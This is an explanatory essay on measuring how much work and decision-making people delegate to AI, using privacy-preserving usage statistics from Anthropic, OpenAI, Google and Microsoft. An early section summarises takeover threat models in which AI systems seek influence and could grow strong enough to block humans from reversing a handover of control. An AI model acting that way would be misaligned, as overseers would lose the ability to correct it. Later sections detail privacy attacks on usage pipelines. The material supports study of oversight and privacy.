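# Privacy-preserving usage data as a measure of how much work is delegated to AI

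## Usage records and the concern about a gradual handover to AI

Several AI companies now publish statistics from their records of how people use their products: Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for ChatGPT, Microsoft for Copilot and Google for Gemini. The statistics give, for example, the share of conversations that concern work, or the occupations whose tasks people bring to the AI. The companies produce them with privacy-preserving analysis, in which software reads the conversations and people see only aggregate results. Most readers of the figures want to know about jobs and productivity. The same records might also help show whether control over decisions is slowly passing from people to AI.

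Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture company asks a chatbot to put three suppliers' offers into a table, then reads the table and picks one. In the second year, the manager asks which offer is best and usually accepts the answer. In the third year, the company's own software sends every offer to an AI model and orders from whichever supplier the model ranks first. Each step saves time, and no one ever has to decide whether AI should run purchasing in general. Employment figures and company accounts might look much the same throughout, since the firm still buys timber and pays a purchasing manager, but the AI company's servers handle every request.

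### What an AI company records

Usage telemetry is the record a company keeps of how people use its product. For a chatbot, this is mainly the chat log, which contains what the user typed or uploaded and what the system answered. According to Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, the metadata kept with the log can include timestamps, the version of the AI system, errors, refusals, and whether the user flagged an answer or asked for a new one. It can also include the user's identity, device and location. So in the first year of the example, the AI company has the three offers, the table and the time of day, but it has the manager's choice only if the manager comes back for help with the order letter.

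An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps with tools after one instruction. If asked to find cheaper hinges, it might search forty websites, write a short program to compare prices, fill in a spreadsheet and draft an email to the best supplier. The record contains one human sentence followed by a long series of tool calls and files. In its June report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) noted that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks like this, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

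The third-year system in the example produces API (application programming interface) traffic, meaning requests that other software sends to a model without anyone typing into a chat window. Anthropic describes its chat data as consumer use and its API data as mostly business use. Its published API figures exclude requests that customers route through another company.

Companies measure the volume of AI use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Token counts roughly indicate how much text a model produces, but they are a poor measure of how consequential that text is. A model generates tens of thousands of tokens to write a forty-page supply contract, but only about one to answer "yes" when asked whether to sign it.

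Nobody could read millions of such records, even with users' permission, so the companies use classifiers, which here are AI models told to answer a fixed question about each conversation. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) said it produced its measures by asking Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts, such as whether the use was personal, educational or for work. Claude would presumably label the purchasing manager's chat as work. Another classifier can match the chat to one of the roughly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It might match a request to compare offers to a task such as evaluating suppliers, and through that task to purchasing occupations.

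Outsiders can do very little of this themselves. Researchers can often collect social media posts, and anyone can crawl public web pages. But conversations with an AI system are private and one-to-one, as Nicholas points out, and companies have been reluctant to share them even with vetted researchers. Their reasons include privacy, security, reputation and trade secrets. The companies' own information is incomplete too. In Nicholas's example, a user who asks for an email demanding payment of a bill could be running a scam or could be owed the money, and the chat would read the same. And when people run a downloaded model on their own machines, there may be no central company able to record anything.

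### The gradual disempowerment argument

The concern about a gradual handover to AI, which makes these records interesting, predates the published statistics. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of it in *What failure looks like* (2019), which begins by setting aside the familiar picture of a powerful AI system seizing control by surprise.

Christiano notes that trial and error works well for goals with a quick, measurable result. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try several approaches and see which one works, but someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no such measure of success. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. Institutions would get better at optimizing proxies. Police forces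 would reduce reported crime, partly by discouraging reports, and companies would raise profits by manipulating their customers. People would notice and fix the proxies for a while, but eventually this work would become too complicated for human reasoning and would go to AI systems optimizing some proxy of their own.

Christiano's most important claim for measurement is that there may be no discrete point at which consensus recognizes that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that actively seek influence, and it ends in sudden breakdown. The first half doesn't require such systems, so it better matches the worry about slow delegation. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that a handover discovered late would be hard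 to reverse. People would already have given most of the world's work to a vast population of AI workers and would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers would be strong enough to prevent a reversal.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* and worked out the mechanism in more detail. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, through actions such as voting, buying and striking. The second is that economies and states need people to function, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where they didn't. A firm needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

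Capable AI removes the need for human participation. A firm that lets AI make its investment and supply decisions could move faster than one that insists on close human oversight, which would put the slower firm under pressure to do the same. States face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems about to take over, which makes the change harder to undo. This can all happen without an AI system seeking power or anybody wanting the result, because each handover is sensible for the person who makes it.

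The feared consequence of this handover is that institutions that can function without people will have less reason to respond to them. The main evidence offered for this link is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such governments can become more autonomous from their citizens, and a government living on taxes from AI profits might do the same. People's ability to steer institutions deliberately would also weaken. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People also couldn't rely on one institution to correct another. For instance, if the state taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, it would no longer depend on its citizens, even though they would depend on it for that income.

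The rentier comparison supports one step of this argument. The rest is reasoning from incentives, and the full sequence has no precedent to check it against. If the argument is right, the handover could be hard to see in ordinary statistics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay well off but lose influence. In the relative case, the economy might thrive by traditional measures. They note that labor's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and a steep fall would be a warning. But labor's share measures pay, so it need not fall when a model takes over choosing a company's suppliers if the purchasing manager keeps drawing a salary.

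A serious objection is that people would push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario makes the loss of influence worse, and none slows it down. Real societies argue about new technologies, form movements for and against them, and sometimes change course abruptly. On this view, a slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition is a product of the model rather than a likely future. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, adds that a gradual process gives people time to study it and act, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could respond.

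Another objection in the notes is that if AI systems do what their owners want, income from capital still flows to human owners, so a small group of very powerful people is a likelier outcome than a powerless humanity. Handing decisions to competent, well-intentioned AI could even be an improvement. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied to a similar point that loyal AI representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems. Several states in an arms race might each have a brilliant and faithful AI diplomat and still fail to stop the race. The author was not certain of this, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. That seems to be the right question, and it can't be settled with usage statistics.

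The objection about pushback, unlike the others, depends partly on what people can see. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and coordinate in time, because firms that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. Christiano expects populist movements for reform but thinks they would generally be badly directed. Jedlička's criticism counts against any claim that the slide is inevitable. But it is much easier to organize protest against a factory closure than against an unnoticed change in who really picks the suppliers. Good measurements would strengthen the optimists' case by giving people something definite to react to.

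Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for measurement, among other responses. They suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the role AI plays in legal processes and policymaking.

### Who publishes usage figures, and for what purpose

In August 2024 Nicholas wrote that AI companies gave outsiders no information about how people used their products. Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Index on 10 February 2025 to understand AI's effects on labor markets and the economy over time. In July 2025 Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft released *Working with AI*, a study intended to measure how applicable generative AI is to different occupations. OpenAI's first large study followed in September 2025, written by its in-house economists and David Deming, a labor economist at Harvard (Harvard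 Gazette, 2025). In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the work into a regular series called Signals, to support workforce decisions and economic policy. Google introduced ATLAS in July 2026. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes it as an ongoing study of how people use the company's AI products at work and in daily life.

Statistics like these are only part of what companies publish about how AI is used. In *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) examined 111 public documents from the major developers, ranging from marketing pages to technical reports. The documents covered potential uses more often than actual ones, and many were vague about their methods.

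The four companies' usage studies grew out of an interest in the economy, so they categorize data by occupation, task, wage, and whether the use is for work or leisure. Detecting a loss of human control is a second, plausible use of the data. Anthropic promises on its Economic Index website to show whether people prefer to "collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude", and its June 2026 report includes a rating of how much room the model has to decide things on its own.

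Still, the companies count conversations, messages and tokens, while Kulveit and colleagues want to count corporate decisions, spending and laws. Inferring the second set from the first requires knowing what people do with the answers they get. When Anthropic launched the Index, it acknowledged that it could not tell whether users were fact-checking Claude's responses or accepting them uncritically. In the second year of the furniture example, the chat log would be the same whether the manager weighed the recommended offer against long experience of the suppliers or simply forwarded it to accounts.

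## How private conversations become published percentages

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic turns private Claude conversations into figures such as the share that concern purchasing. The tool that does this is also called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in 2026 but still refers readers to the 2024 paper for the details. Other companies have since built pipelines with some of the same steps.

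### One conversation through Clio

Suppose the purchasing manager at the furniture company writes to Claude: "I buy timber for Alder & Pike in Asheville. Which of these three offers for kiln-dried oak should we take?" Claude recommends the second offer because its price includes delivery. The manager then asks for a short email placing the order.

The manager's chat first has to be included in Anthropic's sample, and the sampling method affects the percentages. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random, which gave every chat an equal chance of being included. For others, they drew Claude's individual answers at random and kept one per conversation, which favors long chats. A session with forty answers is then about twenty times as likely to be included as the manager's chat. If programmers have longer sessions than people asking for recipes, programming will look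 more common under this method. The published results also left out business customers, so the manager's chat could only count if it came from a personal account.

Next, a small, cheap model answers a list of questions about the chat. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Ordinary software can handle some facets, such as the number of messages. When the facet asks what task the user wants done, the model writes at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. It might write that the task is to compare three offers for timber and recommend one, which omits Alder & Pike, Asheville and the order email.

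An embedding model then turns this sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates that place sentences with similar meanings near each other. A request to compare quotes from office cleaners would be close to the manager's, and a request for a sonnet about oak trees would be far away.

Clio groups nearby points with a standard algorithm called k-means. It starts with k provisional centers, one for each cluster, and assigns every point to its nearest center. It then moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the clusters barely change. Anthropic chooses k to suit the size of the sample, and k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

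A larger model, which has no access to the chats themselves, names each cluster. It compares 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster with 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, such as "Compare supplier quotes and recommend vendors".

Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person could have a thousand chats about the same unusual illness. Tamkin and colleagues did not publish either minimum. Another model then checks the remaining clusters' names and descriptions for private details and rates them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a handful of people, and a score of 2 means it could identify a particular company or school. A score of 3, the lowest that passes,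 means the text might narrow the group down to a few thousand people. If the naming model let "Alder & Pike" through, this check should remove the cluster.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude sorts them into a hierarchy. It proposes broader headings for about 40 neighboring clusters at a time, merges duplicates, and assigns each cluster to the best heading. Then it renames each heading to fit the clusters under it and repeats the process until only a few dozen headings remain. The manager's chat might now be under a heading like "Business operations". The published percentage is the share of sampled conversations under a heading. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

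When a question has a fixed set of answers or asks for a number, the software tallies the replies instead of clustering them, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Anthropic recommends tallies for estimating how common something is, and clusters for getting a sense of what the conversations contain. Two runs of Anthropic Insights on the same data will produce different clusters, so a difference in size between two clusters may mean nothing.

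To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude invent 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects. Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several topics, some of which the model had left out. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

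These are good results for sorting by topic, but the invented chats were probably easier to sort than real ones because Claude wrote each to fit a category. Long, mixed conversations remain a weakness because each one gets a single description, and Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span multiple topics.

The researchers ran their automated privacy checker on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The checker had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples. The examples it was supposed to flag were harmless cluster descriptions with made-up private details, such as names and addresses, inserted. A checker that does very well on such examples can still miss a combination of harmless-looking facts that together identify one person.

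### Fixed labels at OpenAI

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) chose their categories in advance. An internal tool called Privacy Filter first removes personal details from the messages. Five classifiers then each pick a label from a fixed list, and the longest list has 333 entries.

The classifiers label single messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context, because many people use one long conversation for many different subjects. The manager's question about the three offers and the request for an order email would therefore get separate labels, whereas Clio would give the whole chat one summary. This means a percentage of ChatGPT messages isn't directly comparable to a percentage of Claude conversations, even if both are labeled "writing".

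Fixed labels can't reveal uses nobody anticipated, which is the purpose of Clio's clusters. But they make it easier to compare one month with the next, because the categories stay the same. They are also less likely to expose private details, since the output is a label from a list rather than a sentence.

To compare occupations, the researchers linked the labels to outside information about users' jobs in a data clean room. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes this as a secure environment that runs only pre-approved queries and returns results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the matched data contained 60 purchasing managers, a query about them would return no result. The study covered only consumer accounts and excluded people under 18 and anyone not logged in.

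According to a summary from Harvard, no one on the research team saw the content of users' messages. This protects users better than having staff read 200 conversations, but it meant the team could not check the labels against the messages they described. Instead, the team tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public set of about a million chatbot conversations from people who got free access to a model and agreed to share what they wrote.

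Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the study, points out that the WildChat test used only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was measured with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. If people can barely agree on whether an exchange went well, there is often no clear right answer for a model to match. The headline figures on topics are more reliable than any figure on satisfaction, but a kappa of 0.46 still leaves many doubtful cases.

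Google and Microsoft have published less about their methods. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes Google's ATLAS as removing personal details, including health information, and then summarizing each conversation only as far as needed to assign a category. A Microsoft system for studying health conversations is closer to Clio. It scrubs conversations automatically, uses a model to summarize them, and then groups them into named clusters. Neither company has released enough detail, such as the exact prompts, for outsiders to rebuild its system and test it.

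### What "privacy-preserving" guarantees

A company that uses a "privacy-preserving" method still has the conversations, and some employees may be able to read them. At Anthropic, a small number of authorized staff can open conversations for limited purposes such as enforcing the usage policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

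Tamkin and colleagues say formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text descriptions, so they rely on several layers of protection and test the result. "Privacy-preserving" therefore doesn't imply a formal proof of privacy here. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Urania* that these layers depend on how well a language model follows an instruction to leave out private details, and a future model may follow it differently.

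Differential privacy does come with a proof. Let M be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a set of conversations into a published result. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra conversation, say the purchasing manager's. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and for every set E of possible results,

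Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and a reader of the results learns almost nothing about whether the manager's chat was in the data, whatever else the reader knows. The factor rises to 2.7 if ε is 1 and to about 22,000 if ε is 10, at which point the guarantee is very weak.

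The usual way to give a simple count this protection is to add random noise to it. With ε at 1, the noise typically shifts the count by about one conversation, which is too little to notice in a percentage based on a million conversations. The companies could probably protect their main percentages this way with little loss of accuracy. They would have to limit how many they published, because each additional statistic about the same conversations weakens the protection.

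Written descriptions of clusters are much harder to protect, because one odd conversation can change the wording in countless ways. Liu and colleagues at Google Research built Urania so that the model that writes the descriptions never receives the conversations. Urania adds noise when it places the cluster centers and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone. The manager's cluster might come out as "supplier, price, comparison".

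The ε values of the stages add up. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the total was about 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the strictest, and even an ε of 5 allows a factor of almost 150. The loss of detail was still severe. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, unprotected copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The share was 91% with the noise switched off, 72% at the loosest setting and 8% at the strictest, where the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference means little.

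Urania's guarantee also covers single conversations, not people. If the manager asks Claude about suppliers every week for a year, 52 conversations could help an observer work out whether the manager uses Claude for purchasing. The standard bound for all 52 together uses 52 times ε, which leaves practically no guarantee. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem.

Google has nevertheless used Urania in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which reports on what people ask its Nano Banana model to do when they generate or edit images, often of themselves or their families. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer design and covers five methods with differential privacy guarantees. Losing small topics is tolerable in a study of broad trends, but it is a bigger problem for anyone looking for an early sign of a new habit, since new habits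 start small. Clio has a milder form of the same problem because it also drops small clusters.

### What attackers have recovered

Annamalai and two colleagues tested whether an outsider could extract private facts from Clio's published descriptions. One of them, Peter Kairouz, also worked on Urania at Google. They used their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations and added invented medical chats, one at a time, as targets. The attacker could plant conversations in the data, knew the invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out the patient's disease.

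With Claude models running the copy, the attack named the right disease for 39% of the 100 targets. An AI model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22%. A cautious version of the attack, which answered only when it found a disease in the published text, was more worrying. It answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. When Annamalai and colleagues used another company's models, the cautious version answered for 65% and was right 98% of the time. In a separate test with invented programming chats, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56% of them, though the users in those chats had asked for the key to appear unchanged.

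Larger samples made the attack much harder. When the copy processed 100,000 conversations, the attack succeeded for only 2 of the 100 targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues consider two certain disclosures a serious breach, and they are right by the usual standard of privacy research, which is how well a system protects the worst-off person rather than the average one.

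The automated privacy check did nothing to stop the attack. Across four families of models, 163 cluster descriptions revealed the disease, and the checker flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them a perfect score of 5, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that ages and symptoms are common. One would expect this weakness in a checker validated on inserted names and addresses.

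With Claude models, the cautious attack was right 48% of the time against Urania with ε set to 25, compared with 100% against Clio. This setting provides almost no formal guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The noise still helped in practice because it sometimes put a disease into a description when nobody in the cluster had it, so the attacker could no longer trust the description.

Anthropic commissioned its own privacy test before it published cluster descriptions from a pilot with outside researchers in August 2026. It gave the descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and a written list of the harms Anthropic wanted to rule out. The team could not identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text.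 Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation because the link did not identify a person or organization, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

The audit assumed an attacker who uses only what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic had considered attackers who plant conversations and judged that this was possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic reveals a study's time window only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to act. The planted chats would also have to be randomly sampled from an enormous volume of traffic and then get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know more about a study than the general public, and that malicious groups already send very large numbers of conversations to Claude.

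The privacy risk depends on what the company publishes. A table of percentages with fixed labels has no free text in which a diagnosis could appear. Annamalai and colleagues accept that recovering text from OpenAI's system would be unlikely, but they think rare combinations of labels could still expose someone. Open-ended descriptions carry more risk, which grows with the number of people who know a study's design in advance. For such descriptions, the Imperial result is reassuring about ordinary readers but provides little evidence about insiders.

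Publishing whole transcripts is riskier than either. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals, who had consented to the release. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) shows how an AI agent with web search linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. This risk helps explain why the companies prefer to share percentages.

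### How labeling errors distort a percentage

A model labels each conversation and people aren't allowed to read it, so mistakes in the labels are hard to find. The labels also depend heavily on how the researcher words the question. Anthropic's own teams rewrite a question many times over several weeks, checking the results as they go. The outside researchers in the pilot couldn't do that, because every new batch of results would have needed another privacy review. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the conversations.

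Anthropic (2026) reported that some questions that had done well on WildChat gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, unlike Claude's traffic. In one of the three studies, Anthropic removed the results for a question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had caused misleading descriptions. The finding about WildChat also matters for OpenAI, whose published validation used the same dataset.

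A question that requires an answer can produce misleading results. Anthropic gives the invented example of asking for each user's attitude towards running. Claude will supply one for every conversation, and may conclude that somebody who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting still. Similarly, a question about what Claude did wrong will produce a fault in every conversation, even when nothing went wrong. The cluster names then exaggerate these faults, because Clio's instructions slightly favor names that clearly describe harm, so agreeing with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to include an answer option such as "nothing notable".

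Anthropic also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. That study did not validate questions about the model's behavior or the user's emotional state. The 94% figure therefore applies to identifying whether the manager asked about timber, but it doesn't measure how well Claude can tell whether the manager handed over the choice of supplier, which is a question about behavior.

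Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort the share of something uncommon. Suppose the user lets the AI decide in 10% of conversations, and a classifier looks for those conversations. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of them. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Out of 1,000 conversations, 100 are real cases, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. The company would report 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, and half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes.

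In general, if p is the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the reported share is

Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

For a classifier with 90% on both counts, this gives:

| True share | Reported share |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |

The classifier would report 10% even if nobody let the AI decide. It would also understate growth. If the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, the reported share would rise from 18% to 26%, an increase of less than half. The errors cancel when the true share is 50%, so a classifier can appear accurate on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation and still give a misleading share for a rare kind.

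A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the reported share by subtracting the false alarm rate, 1 − Sp, and dividing the result by Se + Sp − 1. In the example, (18% − 10%) ÷ 0.8 gives the true share of 10%. But the company needs the error rates for its own traffic. Suppose specificity was 90% on WildChat but is 95% on the company's conversations. The reported share would then be 13.5%, and correcting it with the WildChat figure would give about 4.4%, less than half the true share.

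Small test sets make the error rates uncertain. If 10% of the conversations in a test set of 149 were real cases, there would be about 15 of them, and one more miss would lower the measured sensitivity by almost seven percentage points.

Changing the classifier can also create a false trend. Tamkin and colleagues said they planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, which should improve the labels. But if a new model raises specificity from 90% to 95% while people's behavior stays the same, the reported share in the example drops from 18% to 13.5%. People would appear to have taken back a quarter of the decisions they had handed to AI. Running the old and new models on the same sample of conversations, and publishing both results, would show how much of the drop came from the switch.

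## Delegating a task and delegating a decision

To count the conversations in which a user lets the AI decide, a company must first define deciding for its classifier. Task delegation means having an AI system carry out a piece of work. Decision delegation means letting the AI system's judgment settle what happens, whoever carries it out. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. In the first year of the furniture example, the purchasing manager delegated only a task, because the chatbot made the table of offers and the manager picked the supplier. In the second year, the manager usually accepted the chatbot's pick but still placed the orders, thus delegating the decision but not the ordering. In the third year, the software both picked the supplier and placed the orders.

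### Who does the work, chooses, checks and can stop it

How much control has passed to the AI depends on who carries out the work, who chooses among the options, who checks the result, and who could still stop or reverse the work. In the third year, the model chooses the supplier and the company's software places the order. The only check might be an accountant glancing at the monthly timber bill. The owner can switch the system off, but can't return oak that the sawmill has already cut to size.

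Engineers and psychologists have studied this kind of distinction for decades. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A well-known ten-step scale for selecting an action goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At step one the machine gives no help. At step four it suggests one option, at step five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At step ten the machine decides everything and ignores the person.

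The scale classifies systems by their design, so it doesn't distinguish between the ways people use a chatbot. A chatbot that recommends a supplier is at step four whether the manager considers the recommendation carefully or accepts it without much thought, but the manager delegates the decision only in the second case.

Separating the analysis of information from the choice is more useful here, because whoever draws up the options does part of the choosing. If an AI system cuts forty suppliers to three and the manager picks one, the AI has rejected thirty-seven suppliers that the manager never considered. Carrying out a task also involves choices, such as where to put the commas when typing up a letter. A choice is worth counting as a decision when the options differ in ways that the user, or somebody else affected, would care about. This is a matter of degree, so any classifier for decision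 delegation needs a fairly arbitrary cutoff.

### Whether people check what they approve

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on the system's wrong advice. In a 1992 flight simulator experiment, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

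In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot. They gave 359 people seven puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80%.

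The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some participants would have made the same mistake alone. The overall scores are a better measure. People answered 46% of the puzzles correctly without a chatbot, 71% when the available chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, even though it was wrong about half the time.

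Professionals doing their own work seem to be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent in the studies where experts did tasks from their own field.

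But experts at work often have other things to do. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete for their attention. However, *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumor. AI advice that matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake, but less so under time pressure.

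The employer's rules also matter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. It concludes that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their training and procedures. With all this variation, an AI company can't apply a standard rate of unchecked acceptance from the research to its logs. Two customers with identical logs could differ greatly in how many decisions their staff actually make.

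### Four cases

Suppose the furniture company asks a chatbot to translate the assembly instructions for a bookcase into German and uses the first answer. The AI does all the translating but decides very little, because the company's engineers have already decided how the bookcase fits together. Anthropic would probably count this as automation, its term for conversations in which Claude completes a task with little user input. A high automation share could therefore consist mostly of work in which people delegated few decisions.

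The log would contain both texts, so a classifier should easily recognize the translation as a delegated task. But the log would not include what happened next. A German-speaking colleague might have corrected the text before printing, or the company might have printed it unread. If nobody at the company can read German, the company has effectively delegated the checking to the AI too, and every bookcase could ship with a wrong figure for its maximum load.

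Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, and resigns the next morning because the answer was yes. The person has delegated the decision to the AI, even though the AI's only task was to write a few paragraphs. OpenAI's classifier would probably label the question "asking", a category that also includes looking up a date, rather than "doing". The log would include the question and answer but not the resignation.

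Researchers have had to ask people whether they follow such advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of these participants reported that they had followed its advice. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. But 60% of the control group, who had talked to the chatbot about their hobbies, also reported following its advice. Part of the 76% may therefore reflect how readily people say yes to this question, or how easy it is to follow a small suggestion.

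The transcripts offered few clues about who would follow the advice. The chatbot's messages were about as long for people who followed the advice as for people who didn't. Conversations with more suggestions relative to their length were somewhat more likely to lead to action, but the link is far too weak for an AI company to tell which users acted.

Following advice also doesn't prove that someone accepted it unexamined. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish people convinced by a chatbot's reasons from those who simply defer to it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites their finding that participants adopted moral advice less often when its justification was bad, so at least some of them were evidently weighing the reasons. A chat log contains the chatbot's reasons but may not include the user's response to them.

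An online shop could automate refunds without any chat. Its software would send each claim to a model through the API, together with the shop's policy, and pay the customer if the model answered "approve". The log would contain the policy, the claims and thousands of one-word answers, so the AI's choice would be easier to see than in the other cases. But the log would look the same if the software only queued the approved claims for an employee, or if the shop were testing the system on last year's claims.

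The wording of the policy also affects how much the model decides. If the shop refunds anything returned within 30 days, the owner has made the decision and the model applies it. If the policy is to refund customers "where reasonable", the model has to decide what is reasonable for each claim. A classifier could in principle detect this difference, because the policy is in the prompt. It couldn't detect whether the shop can recover a mistaken payment, or whether customers with rejected claims can reach a person.

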